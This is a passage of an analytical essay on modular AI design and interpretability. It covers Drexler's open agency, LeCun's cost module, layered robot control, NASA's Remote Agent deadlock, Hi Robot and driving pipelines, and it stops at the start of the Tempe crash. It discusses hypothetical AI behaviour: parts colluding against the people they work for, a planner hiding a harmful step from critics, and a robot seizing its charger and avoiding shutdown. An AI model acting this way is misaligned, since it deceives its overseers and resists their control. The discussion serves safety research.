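Drexler proposes organising AI as an "open agency". Much writing on AI risk instead imagines a unitary agent, which has its own goals, makes plans that nobody else can see, and carries them out. Suppose a company wants to use an open agency to build a factory on a given site for 80 million euros. It prompts several generative models with this goal, and they produce competing plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and most are discarded. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, and independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. In a later account of open agency, people choose between the plans.

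Drexler expects building AI from separate parts to limit the system's aims in two ways. A planning model receives its goal as a prompt, so people can change the goal without facing an agent that defends the old one. The agents that carry out the plan get bounded tasks. One assigned to buy steel, for example, has a deadline and a budget, which leave little room for an open-ended project of its own.

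He argues that plans aid interpretability because other components must be able to act on them, so a plan can't remain a pattern of activity inside the network that wrote it. He adds that people may be able to read plans too, "with caveats", and that critics can reject plans with poor explanations. But an instruction can be usable without being explained. A purchasing agent can act on "Order 40 tonnes of solvent", while an inspector may wonder why the factory wants so much. Leventov made the general objection that producing plans is not the same as being interpretable. Even if a plan includes a reason, the inspector still has to ask whether the reason is faithful, as with the messages in ACE.

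Drexler stresses that his model specifies roles and relationships but not which systems fill them. A very large and capable AI model could fill any role. The main difference from CoEm is that Conjecture limits how capable each part is, whereas Drexler limits what each part may do and relies on other parts to check it.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the general idea of dividing AI into services. He argued that either the separate services miss what makes intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them becomes a general intelligence and brings back the whole control problem. Defenders of Drexler's approach replied that the parts can be capable, because the approach assumes that capable systems with separate roles would find it hard to collude against the people they work for. Researchers could test this assumption. For example,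 they could give a planning model a reason to hide a harmful step, then compare how often the step gets past critics built on the same model and critics built on different ones. Drexler asks for diverse and independent evaluators, but including several critics in a design doesn't ensure that they are independent.

Drexler reports no experiment. He argues partly from everyday practice, since people already ask a model for several suggestions and pick one. In his example of planning a trip, the only bounded action is making the reservations. Early language-model agents such as AutoGPT hardly followed this pattern, because they planned and acted in one continuous loop. Drexler accepts that a unitary agent may be better for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving a car. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people would still want agents as one of the questions he leaves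 underexplored.

### Does a label make a part readable?

Both proposals assume that a system is easier to understand when its parts have known functions. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed a version of this assumption, the belief that logical and probabilistic models are inherently readable and neural networks are not.

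His example is a small probabilistic model of a slippery pavement. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone turns on the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model calculates the probability of any combination of these events by multiplying five terms:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

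The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of rain in a given season. The formula looks easy to interpret until someone replaces the words with letters:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D)

Without the labels, the calculation is exactly the same, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. It could equally describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

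Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world. A researcher who claims that a neuron, or a variable named "tree", represents trees has to show that it responds to trees and not, say, to anything green. The variable's name doesn't help to show this, and it may even do harm by making people feel that they have already checked. He suggests that the success of neural networks is lucky in one respect, because their users can at least see that they don't know what the parts mean.

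The commenters accepted much of this but disputed the title. One pointed out that the comparison depends on who made the parts. In a hand-built model, an engineer decides what each variable stands for and then chooses the numbers to fit. An engineer could build a readable neural network the same way, but nobody would call that deep learning. So learning may be what makes a system opaque, whatever kind of model is used. Another commenter similarly distinguished optimising each piece for a job that people have defined from optimising everything end to end, and thought the first approach would let developers build larger systems before something went badly wrong, though those systems would probably perform somewhat worse.

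Size also affects how easy a model is to understand. A model with 5 unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. A model with a trillion numbers is still a thousand times smaller than one with a quadrillion, but nobody can read either. Wentworth agreed that probabilistic models may be more interpretable by degree, but held that the central difficulty is the same for both.

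Another reply concerned what developers know about a system's structure. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a huge probabilistic model, they would count this as great progress, even if they still did not understand the model itself. Developers who use a probabilistic model from the start already know this much about their system. Wentworth partly accepted this argument too.

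A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave three examples of large models that people understand, at least collectively: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. People wrote all three. The commenter said that writing such models automatically was "only in its infancy", and its best-known successes were on small problems such as recognising handwritten characters. A sceptic replied that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, and that no one knows how to attach English names to a great physicist's intuitions.

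Wentworth's argument shows that a part's name is not evidence of what the part does. It doesn't show that all systems are equally hard to check, and the replies give good reasons to think some are easier. An engineer can test all five variables in the sprinkler model in an afternoon, for example by switching "sprinkler" on and checking whether the pavement gets wetter while the chance of rain stays the same. CoEm's promise of readable parts is therefore more credible when people write the parts themselves than when they train them. The names of trained parts need a separate test, and in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with two named levels, such a test produced evidence against the names.

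### Modules that people build and modules that people find

Daniel Filan proposed making AI safer through "mechanistic transparency", which means understanding how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Rohin Shah doubted that this was feasible for a complex system. When a laptop was offered as an example of something too complex to understand in this way, a defender of Filan's approach objected. Nobody understands a whole laptop at once, but engineers understand its components, and how they fit together, well enough to design and repair it.

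Shah replied that two different plans were being confused. In one, developers build a few small, single-purpose networks, study them until they understand them, use them to build larger modules, and repeat. He agreed that this could give developers the kind of understanding laptop makers have. In the other, developers train a large network end to end, with an added incentive to form modules, and then try to work out what the modules do. Shah compared this to a laptop that fell out of the sky before anyone had made one. It would have clear parts, but engineers would have no earlier, simpler laptops to learn from.

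He thought the gradual plan would be much less competitive, because developing modules one at a time is slow and gives up the advantages of end-to-end training. He suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system end to end, find out what its modules do, and use those modules in training a more capable one. This would keep some of the speed, but at every round the developers would have to reverse-engineer a trained system whose workings they didn't know.

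CoEm belongs with the gradual plan. An open agency could fit either plan, since Drexler requires people to check a planning model's output but not to understand its internals.

### A separate part for the system's goals

Separation could also help people steer a system if they could put its goals in one place and leave everything else to learning. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was at Meta, proposes such a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory tracks states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. The cost module produces a single number, the "energy", which measures the agent's discomfort.

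The cost of a state s has two components:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training can't change. It might be high when a robot touches something hot or has little power left, and low when people nearby are happy. TC comes from a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for later problems. To choose what to do, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action or the first few, and can then repeat the process.

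LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds that this module could penalise violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. The design is attractive for control because engineers could find and read the agent's basic drives in one module.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that such an architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone works out what to write in the intrinsic cost. He argues that LeCun's few sentences on the subject suggest the wrong approach.

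LeCun mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. A robot driven to keep its battery full has a reason to get control of the charger if it predicts that its owner may not recharge it. Pain and curiosity lead to similar results. Byrnes argues that removing these three drives would not be enough, because almost any strong goal, even a harmless-sounding one such as designing a better solar cell, makes it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the robot well is not a reliable answer either. Human employees usually repay kindness because they have other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms, and engineers would have to build those into the robot.

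LeCun lists social drives, such as pleasure at seeing people happy, but doesn't explain how to program them, so Byrnes sketches a method. Workers would watch video from the robot and rate each frame on five questions, such as whether people nearby are joyful or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thank it endlessly. The frozen network might give this scene top scores for company, joy and praise, and a zero for pain.

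The frozen network that scores kindness and the critic that predicts future scores both have to evaluate situations unlike any they learned from. The actor searches for plans with a low cost, so it tends to find the cases in which these networks are wrong. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score because of a flaw in the critic. An actor that considers 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding at least one such plan (1 − 0.999^10), while an actor that considers 1,000 has a 63% chance. The larger search makes the system more dangerous even though the critic is no worse. An open agency faces the same problem when it generates many diverse plans, although several critics with different flaws would catch some of the bad ones.

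Byrnes says he is guessing at the details, so his heroin example refutes only one way of filling in LeCun's sketch. His more general point is harder to avoid, because a separate module for goals gives engineers a place to put them without specifying what they should be. A commenter asked whether this missing piece was basically the whole alignment problem, and Byrnes agreed that the paper made no progress on it. He thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains somehow produce kindness, but he argues that researchers should find it before they build the rest. Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet some of Byrnes's objections.

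The parts of LeCun's design are also not fully separate. The intrinsic cost is calculated from a description of the world produced by the perception module. Because that module learns, further training can change what the description means, as it can with the messages between ACE's layers. If the third number in the description represents human distress when engineers write the cost but something else later, the unchanged formula penalises the wrong thing. LeCun also lets the configurator modulate the intrinsic cost, so a fault in the configurator could alter goals that are meant to be fixed. Because he also rules out changes from outside the agent, engineers who find a mistake in the formula after the agent is running would have no approved way to correct it.

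Like the two proposals above, the design was a plan when LeCun published it. Meta AI acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how to train the critic and build the configurator.

### Good parts, bad whole

Leventov argued, against both CoEm and open agency, that even if engineers understood every part of a system and every part did what its users wanted, the whole system would not necessarily be understandable or aligned. Someone would still have to demonstrate those properties for the particular architecture.

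A café's ordering system shows why. The café sells 100 loaves a day and throws away any left over. One part of the system forecasts tomorrow's demand from today's figures, and another orders 10% more than the forecast so that the café doesn't run out. Each rule fits on one line, serves the owner, and passes its tests. In testing, figures of 100 give a forecast of 100, and a forecast of 100 gives an order of 110.

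The result depends on which figures the forecasting part reads. If it reads sales, the order stays at 110. If someone has connected it to yesterday's order by mistake, each order is 1.1 times the one before. If it reads the average of the two, the next order is 1.1 × (0.5 × the last order + 0.5 × 100), which settles at about 122. With a starting order of 100, the orders develop as follows:

| Forecast based on | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
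| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Average of sales and last order | 110 | 122 | 122 |
| Last order | 110 | 259 | 1,745 |

On the first day the three versions are identical, so a one-day test of the complete system would miss the fault as well. Reading the messages wouldn't help much either, since "forecast 110, order 121" accurately describes what each part did. To find the problem, an engineer has to follow the loop from the order back to the forecast and notice that every trip around it multiplies the number by more than one. Simon's argument requires this coupling between parts to be weak.

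Organisations made of people can go wrong in a similar way. Conjecture argued that society knows how to build safe and beneficial systems out of human-level parts. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of AI companies, whose leaders race each other towards a technology that some of them consider dangerous. If CoEms replaced the staff, as in Conjecture's litmus test, the companies would presumably still race.

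Drexler's budgets offer partial protection, because a limit on the whole system can work even when nobody understands the loop. A ceiling of 500 loaves would stop the café's runaway orders on day 17, when the system tries to order 505. But the limit has to apply to the right quantity, because a monitor that rejects only orders more than 15% above the previous day's would approve all of the café's orders.

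## Robot control in layers, from Brooks to vision-language-action models

Engineers have run layered robots since the 1980s, so robot control has a record of working systems and their failures, which cognitive emulation and open agency lack. In the mid-1980s most researchers built mobile robots' control systems as a pipeline called sense–plan–act. A sensing part turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution part carried it out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that research focused almost entirely on modelling and planning, because executing a plan seemed as easy as running a computer program.

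A person can read much of the information such a robot stores, including its map and plan, but both may be out of date. Suppose a robot scans an empty corridor and plans for thirty seconds, and someone steps into the corridor after ten. The finished plan is easy to read, but it still treats the corridor as empty. Later steps in a plan can also go wrong when an earlier one has an unexpected result. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which people chase a robot to press its emergency stop after it has made a wrong turn.

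In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of MIT objected to building robot control as a pipeline of stages, because engineers have to build every stage before the robot can move, and a later change to one stage's interfaces requires changes to the neighbouring stages. Parnas had made much the same complaint about software modules that follow the steps of a flowchart. Brooks also wanted a robot that could pursue several goals at once and keep going when a sensor failed. His example of competing goals was a robot inspecting a railway track. When it hears a train, getting off the track matters more than finishing the inspection, but the robot still has to keep its balance.

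### Allen, a robot that works after the first layer

Brooks divided the problem by behaviour. Each of his layers connects sensors to motors and makes the robot do something complete, and each new layer adds a more specific behaviour to those below. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects up to reasoning about how objects behave. His first robot, later named Allen, had working versions of the lowest two and a partial version of the third:

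| Layer | What the robot does once the layer is running | How the layer affects the one below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Avoid | Sits in open space, moves away from anything that approaches, and halts before a collision | – |
| 1. Wander | Sets off in a new random direction about every ten seconds | Replaces layer 0's escape commands with its own headings |
| 2. Explore | Heads for a distant place that looks reachable | Replaces the random headings with chosen ones |

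Layer 0 treats every object the sonar detects as a source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. One module adds up the forces. Another, called Runaway, makes the robot turn and move away if the total is large enough. A third halts the robot when something is straight ahead.

Brooks debugged this layer thoroughly and then left it unchanged. Layer 1 has a module called Wander, which picks a heading, and one called Avoid, which treats the heading as an attractive force and adds it to the repulsive forces from layer 0. Avoid sends the result along a wire to the motor module's input, where Runaway's commands also arrive. For a fixed time after each message, Avoid's commands replace Runaway's. Brooks called this suppression. He also used inhibition, which blocks a module's output without replacing it. He named the design the subsumption architecture because higher layers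 subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

Runaway keeps computing and sending commands while Avoid suppresses them. If layer 1 stops sending messages, the suppression expires and Runaway controls the motors again. The halt reflex works throughout because no higher layer suppresses it. So if an upper layer fails by sending no messages, the robot loses some abilities but can still avoid obstacles.

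Layer 2 starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering, looks for a corridor of free space and sends its own headings to the Avoid module, replacing those from Wander. Brooks meant it to use stereo cameras, but the stereo module wasn't ready, so he used sonar.

The robot did not always go where layer 2 directed it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) writes that it did not "remain true to the desires of the upper layer". Suppose a faulty sonar reading puts the goal behind a wall, the goal pulls with a constant force of 10, and the wall pushes back with a force of 10/d², where d is the distance to the wall in metres. At 2 metres the push is only 2.5, so the robot advances. At 1 metre the push is 10, the forces cancel, and the robot stops. The real robot got stuck this way until layer 2 detected that it was idle and began a new search. Layer 2 also had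 to measure the robot's actual movement from its wheels and send corrections.

An inspector who read only layer 2's heading would therefore have predicted the wrong movement. The inspector could have worked out the right movement by also reading the repulsive forces, because Brooks had defined what every number meant.

### What the layers of subsumption hide

Allen's parts largely do what their names describe. Brooks ran the robot with layer 0 alone and then added the other layers one at a time, so each run amounts to an ablation of the layers above. When the robot ran only layer 0, two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing in several hours of operation, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly.

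Some behaviour in Brooks's robots came from several layers acting together. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars whose whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer attracted them to moving objects and another stopped them when something was too close, so they followed people at a short distance. Brooks considered it a key feature of his robots that seemingly purposeful behaviour came from simpler parts without that purpose. It also made the robots harder to inspect, because no single module was responsible for following at a distance.

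The approach had trouble with harder tasks. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices, was the most capable of the subsumption robots, but Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task without a mistake. He quotes a 1991 critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture and found it "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers tap into the wires inside lower ones, which violates Parnas's principle of information hiding. Engineers therefore can't design the layers independently, and even a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of the whole controller. Hartley and Pipitone added that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one, which the architecture does not readily allow. Gat was promoting a rival design, but Brooks also made his own more modular. His later programming language grouped processes into behaviours that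 could send each other messages but could not access each other's internals.

### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, also had layers, but its upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. It fetched foam coffee cups and carried them to a light. Tooth and an outdoor robot that used the same method ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth's builders could change its task only by rewriting its program.

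At least three groups solved this problem at about the same time, and more or less independently, by putting a third part between a fast controller and a slow planner. James Firby had described such a division in his 1989 thesis, along with a system for the middle part called Reactive Action Packages. It breaks a task into skills the robot can perform, watches whether they are bringing the goal closer, and tries another method if they are not. In Gat's version the three parts are the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator:

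| Part | Job | What it may remember | Time it may take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall | Almost nothing, and only briefly | A short, fixed time per cycle |
| Sequencer | Chooses the next behaviour and responds to failures | What has happened so far | Short compared with changes around the robot |
| Deliberator | Searches and plans | Predictions about the future | Long enough for several behaviours to come and go |

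Gat divides the work by memory because anything a robot stores can become false. Brooks stored as little as possible and had the robot look again, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". But sensors can also fail, as when a sonar pulse glances off a smooth wall and never returns, so the robot doesn't detect the wall it is heading for. A robot that remembers the wall for a few seconds is safer. Gat therefore allows the controller some memory but requires it to expire after a fixed time, which limits how long the robot can act on false information.

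The time limits have a similar purpose, since a long search in the controller would leave the robot driving on old sensor readings. Gat measures speed relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If they changed slowly enough, the controller could contain a planner, and the design would revert to sense–plan–act.

Gat also wants the controller to "fail cognizantly", meaning that it should detect its failures even when it can't prevent them, so that the sequencer can try something else. Every basic behaviour in his design must report its failures, whereas in the Autonomous Cognitive Entity a lower layer uses a significance filter to select which events to report.

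Gat's robot Alfred shows how the parts work together. At a contest in 1993, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but not its own position on the map. The controller followed a wall with its sonars, ignored any reading that suddenly put the wall much further away, and stopped if it travelled two metres without a valid reading. The sequencer recorded each turn in the wall. After each turn, the deliberator compared the sequence so far with the map. Once only one place matched, the deliberator had Alfred's position and planned the route.

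When an obstacle was directly in front of the robot, the controller did not turn it either way, because it had no information for choosing a direction. The sequencer made that choice instead. An engineer investigating a bad turn could therefore tell whether it was an automatic reaction by the controller or a decision by the sequencer.

Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, and one person wrote all its contest code in three days. It had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when one was near. Its parts weren't strictly separated either. Backing away after a collision belonged in the sequencer, but Gat put it in the controller to relieve the strain on the motors quickly. Gat acknowledges that the three-way division is based on experience with robots, not theory.

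### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA gave a similar architecture control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October. The software, called Remote Agent, received goals from the ground and worked out the commands on board. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its parts. A mission manager selected the goals for the next period, and a planner turned them into a schedule of activities. An executive, much like Gat's sequencer, broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked progress. Its developers wrote it with language extensions that Gat had created. A diagnosis part called Livingstone compared the commands with the spacecraft's reported state, used a model of the hardware to infer what had failed, and suggested repairs.

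The team tested the parts mostly separately, giving the planner about 200 variations of goals and starting conditions and Livingstone hundreds of likely failures. Only about twenty more scenarios tested all the parts together. The interfaces to the spacecraft were the same on every test computer, so the team could run most tests on cheap, fast machines and keep the realistic ones, which allowed only ten tests in four weeks, for the most important cases. Nayak and colleagues count over 800 bugs found and fixed in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, count only 100 to 200 over 18 months, but both groups say the cheaper machines exposed most of the problems.

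Testing the parts separately also hid some wrong assumptions. The planner's tests assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour. The team also compressed a six-day scenario into two days. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time before it found a plan. Engineers then worked out 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 starting times around them. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so they prepared a procedure for that case.

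NASA had a way to control Remote Agent that did not depend on any of these tests. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through one small manager program, and a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut the experiment off. This arrangement resembles the safety controllers that engineers now verify separately, and it worked without anyone having to understand a fault first.

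### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. Engineers soon saw from the planner's data that its search was taking a different path than in ground tests. They eventually traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that did not match the version on the ground, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. The team also made a camera switch appear stuck, and the agent responded with a new plan that left the camera on.

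At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent hadn't ordered the ion engine to stop. SpaceDaily (1999) reported that the component that issued commands had suspended operation while other parts kept running. The spacecraft was healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and halted the experiment that afternoon, when it had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

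By evening they had found the cause in the executive. Two tasks that ran at the same time were each waiting for a signal from the other, which programmers call a deadlock. One of the tasks kept a count of the signals it had seen, so that it would not go to sleep when a new one had arrived. The fault required an unlucky order of events:

1. Task A compares its count with the current number of signals. Both are 7, so it decides to sleep until the next signal.
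2. Before A falls asleep, task B sends signal 8.
3. A goes to sleep and waits for signal 9.
4. B waits for a signal from A, which A would send only after waking.

The remedy is to make the comparison and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

NASA researchers had found an error of this form two years earlier. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues analysed some of the executive's core services with SPIN, a model checker, which explores every possible order in which tasks can take their steps and reports any order that violates a stated requirement. They first reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. The checks took between half a second and 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. They exposed five errors, one of which had the same gap between checking a counter and going to sleep. The developers said ordinary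 testing would not have found them.

The task that failed in flight was in a neighbouring part of the executive, and programmers wrote it after the 1997 analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues had been evaluating a method and had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive. Because the system was divided into parts, they could examine one small part exhaustively, but their result applied only to that part. The programmers who wrote the new code did not apply the general lesson that this way of waiting for signals was unsafe.

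Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch the bug. The journalist McHale quotes Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team as saying that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never shown it. An error that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs (1 − 0.999^3000), but one that occurs in one run in 10,000 has only a 26% chance. These figures hold only if flight resembles the ground tests, but the order in which tasks run depends on the computer and on whatever else is running on it.

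After the flight, Havelund's group tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model of those lines without knowing what the first group suspected. By Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock. Both groups had noticed how much the code resembled the 1997 error, which made the search much easier.

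The error was simple to correct, and the team wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because nobody had tested the changed system enough. A review board had also grown more cautious before the experiment began, turning down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Although the design separated the system into parts, each fix still meant testing the whole system again.

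The unpatched agent flew a new six-hour scenario on Friday and achieved the remaining objectives. During that run, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the real state, the danger Gat associates with stored information, but this time the mismatch did no harm.

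### A slow model that instructs a fast one

Engineers wrote the parts of Allen, Alfred and Remote Agent by hand. In newer robots, trained networks do the reasoning and control the movement. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence with two such networks. The upper one is a vision-language model, a language model that also processes images. The lower one is a vision-language-action model, which starts from the same kind of network but is trained further to produce movements. Robotics researchers use the word "policy" for a network that turns observations into actions.

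The division of inputs is easiest to see in symbols. Let I be the camera images, r the user's request, c a short command such as "pick up the lettuce", q the positions of the robot's joints, and A the next short series of movements. The upper model produces a command with probability

p(c | I, r)

and the lower model produces movements with probability

p(A | I, c, q).

The request r does not appear in the lower formula. If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, the lower model receives a series of commands instead of the request itself. Each command is for a movement that usually lasts one to three seconds. The lower model therefore can't bypass a command by using the original request, as the booking part might in the Lisbon example.

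The two models run at different speeds, as in Gat's design. The lower one produces movements at a high rate, and the upper one reconsiders its command once a second or as soon as the user speaks. The upper model is closer to a sequencer than to a deliberator, because it looks at the scene again and chooses the next command rather than working out a long plan in advance.

To train the system, people steered the robot by hand through whole tasks. The researchers cut the recordings into short skills and labelled each one. They then gave another vision-language model the images and a label, and prompted it to generate something a user might have said just before. For example, "Can you add some lettuce for me?" might precede "Pick up the lettuce". The upper model learned to predict the label from the images and the generated request. The lower model learned the movements separately, from the recordings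 and their labels. Because the upper model's commands were trained to match the labels, nothing in training rewarded the two models for developing a private code.

### Correcting a robot while it works

A person can interrupt this robot in ordinary language. If it is clearing a table and reaches for a cup that someone still wants, the person can say "that's not trash". The upper model immediately runs again with the current images, so it can identify what "that" refers to, and then sends a new command to the lower model. When the objection no longer applies, the person can tell the robot to return to the earlier task.

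Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on a one-armed robot, a two-armed robot, and a two-armed robot on a mobile base. The robots had to clear messy tables, make sandwiches and shop for groceries, with some requests involving several stages and some feedback given during the work. The comparison systems included a version of Hi Robot that took its commands from a general vision-language model over the internet, and a "flat" system in which one vision-language-action model received the request directly. Hi Robot was better than these systems at both doing what the person intended and completing the task.

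The flat system is a rough ablation of the upper layer, and its weaker results suggest that the layer improves performance. The comparison with a general model suggests that the upper layer's commands also need to match what the lower model can do. Hi Robot's upper model was trained on labels for skills the robot had performed, while a general model may well produce a sensible instruction that the lower model was never trained to carry out.

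Earlier systems also accepted spoken corrections, but a narrower range of them. Shi and colleagues mention their own earlier system, YAY Robot, which could respond in real time but handled only one kind of request and the human-written corrections in its training data.

The upper model can add a spoken reply, such as a confirmation, to its output. The user hears only this reply, which the software plays aloud and removes before passing the command to the lower model. In principle, the same step could produce the reply "Sure, I'll leave the cup" and the command "pick up the cup." Finding out what the arm was told therefore requires logging the command. Even the command contains no reason that could be tested for faithfulness.

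### Words or learned vectors

A designer could replace the command with a vector, a row of numbers that the upper model learns to produce and the lower model learns to use. A vector can carry much more information than a short command. Five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form at most 1,000^5 messages, or about 50 bits, while a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 8,192 bits. "Pick up the glass" doesn't specify where to grip the glass, how fast to move or how full it is. A vector could include all of this, which might help the lower model move the robot more smoothly.

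Vectors also suit end-to-end training better than words do, because their values can change by small amounts. But such training doesn't specify what the vector should represent, so the vector may mix information about the choice of object with information about the grip and the lighting.

Allen's layers also exchanged vectors, but people could read them because Brooks had defined them as a direction and a force. To read a learned vector, researchers have to train another model to translate it into words. The translation shows what information the vector contains, but the lower model may use only part of that information, or use information the translation leaves out.

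People can still intervene on a vector they can't read. To test whether it controls the choice of object, they can record the vector when the robot reaches for a cup, insert it when the robot is about to reach for a plate, and see what the arm does. But a cook who wants the tomatoes left out can't use this method. With a word interface, the cook needs only a sentence, and an engineer can set up a simple rule that blocks every command containing "knife" while a child is in the room.

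The rule would protect the child only if the arm uses the knife when told to and not otherwise. This can't be taken for granted with words either.

### Whether the arm follows the command

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) has "Advanced Embodied Reasoning, Thinking, and Motion Transfer" in its subtitle. Robots that put their reasoning into words appeal to anyone who has to supervise them, but the supervisor still needs to know how closely the movement follows the words. Allen's movement departed from the upper layer's heading because Brooks had designed the lower layers to add their own forces, whereas a trained motor policy can depart from its command without anyone having designed it to.

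In Hi Robot, both models receive the camera images, so the lower model could learn to choose its movement partly from the picture and give the command less weight than its designers intended. Its training data may encourage this. Suppose that 95% of the recorded scenes have a single cup within reach, so only one action makes sense, and that the other 5% have two equally likely objects. A policy that ignores the command, taking the only object or guessing between two, would still appear to follow it in 97.5% of scenes (95% plus half of the remaining 5%).

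Shi and colleagues report that vision-language-action models can follow a wide variety of simple commands but usually fail on complex ones, so they added an upper layer. They measured success for the whole system, which doesn't show whether a robot that clears the table correctly followed each command or followed some and guessed the rest from the picture.

An engineer could test whether a policy follows the command or just responds to the scene by changing the command while keeping the scene fixed. For example, the engineer could put a cup and a fork in the same positions in front of the robot for 100 trials, sending "pick up the cup" in half of them and "pick up the fork" in the other half. A policy that follows the command picks up the named object in nearly all the trials, while one that always picks up the cup gets 50 right. The engineer should also try commands that the scene makes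 unlikely, such as putting a clean plate in the bin, because a supervisor's correction often asks for something other than what the scene suggests.

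## Automated driving: separate modules or one network

Engineers have traditionally built the software of an automated car as a pipeline, in which each module passes its results to the next. Perception finds objects in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and sorts them into classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next to work out each object's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the objects will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. The order resembles the sense–plan–act pipeline of early robots, but a car repeats the cycle continually while it moves.

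The alternative to separate modules is a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to ALVINN, an early neural network that computed steering commands from images of the road. PilotNet, a later and deeper network, learned to steer on real roads from recordings of human drivers.

Imitating drivers in this way works badly where the right action depends on where the car is going. Suppose half the recorded drivers at a junction turn the wheel 30 degrees left and half turn it 30 degrees right. A network trained to minimise its squared steering error will output the average, 0 degrees, and drive straight ahead between the two roads. Researchers solved this by giving the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image.

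Small steering errors are harder to deal with. When a network lets the car drift towards the kerb, it receives views that are rare in recordings of careful drivers, so it steers worse and the car drifts further. A single network has no interfaces between modules where information can be lost, but its errors can still build up over time.

Guan and colleagues say that the modular pipeline gives each module a clear objective and makes failures relatively easy to interpret. They also call its interfaces brittle, partly because developers train perception on measures that have little to do with planning. For example, a score that counts detected objects may weight a parked van behind the car the same as a child in front of it.

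### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

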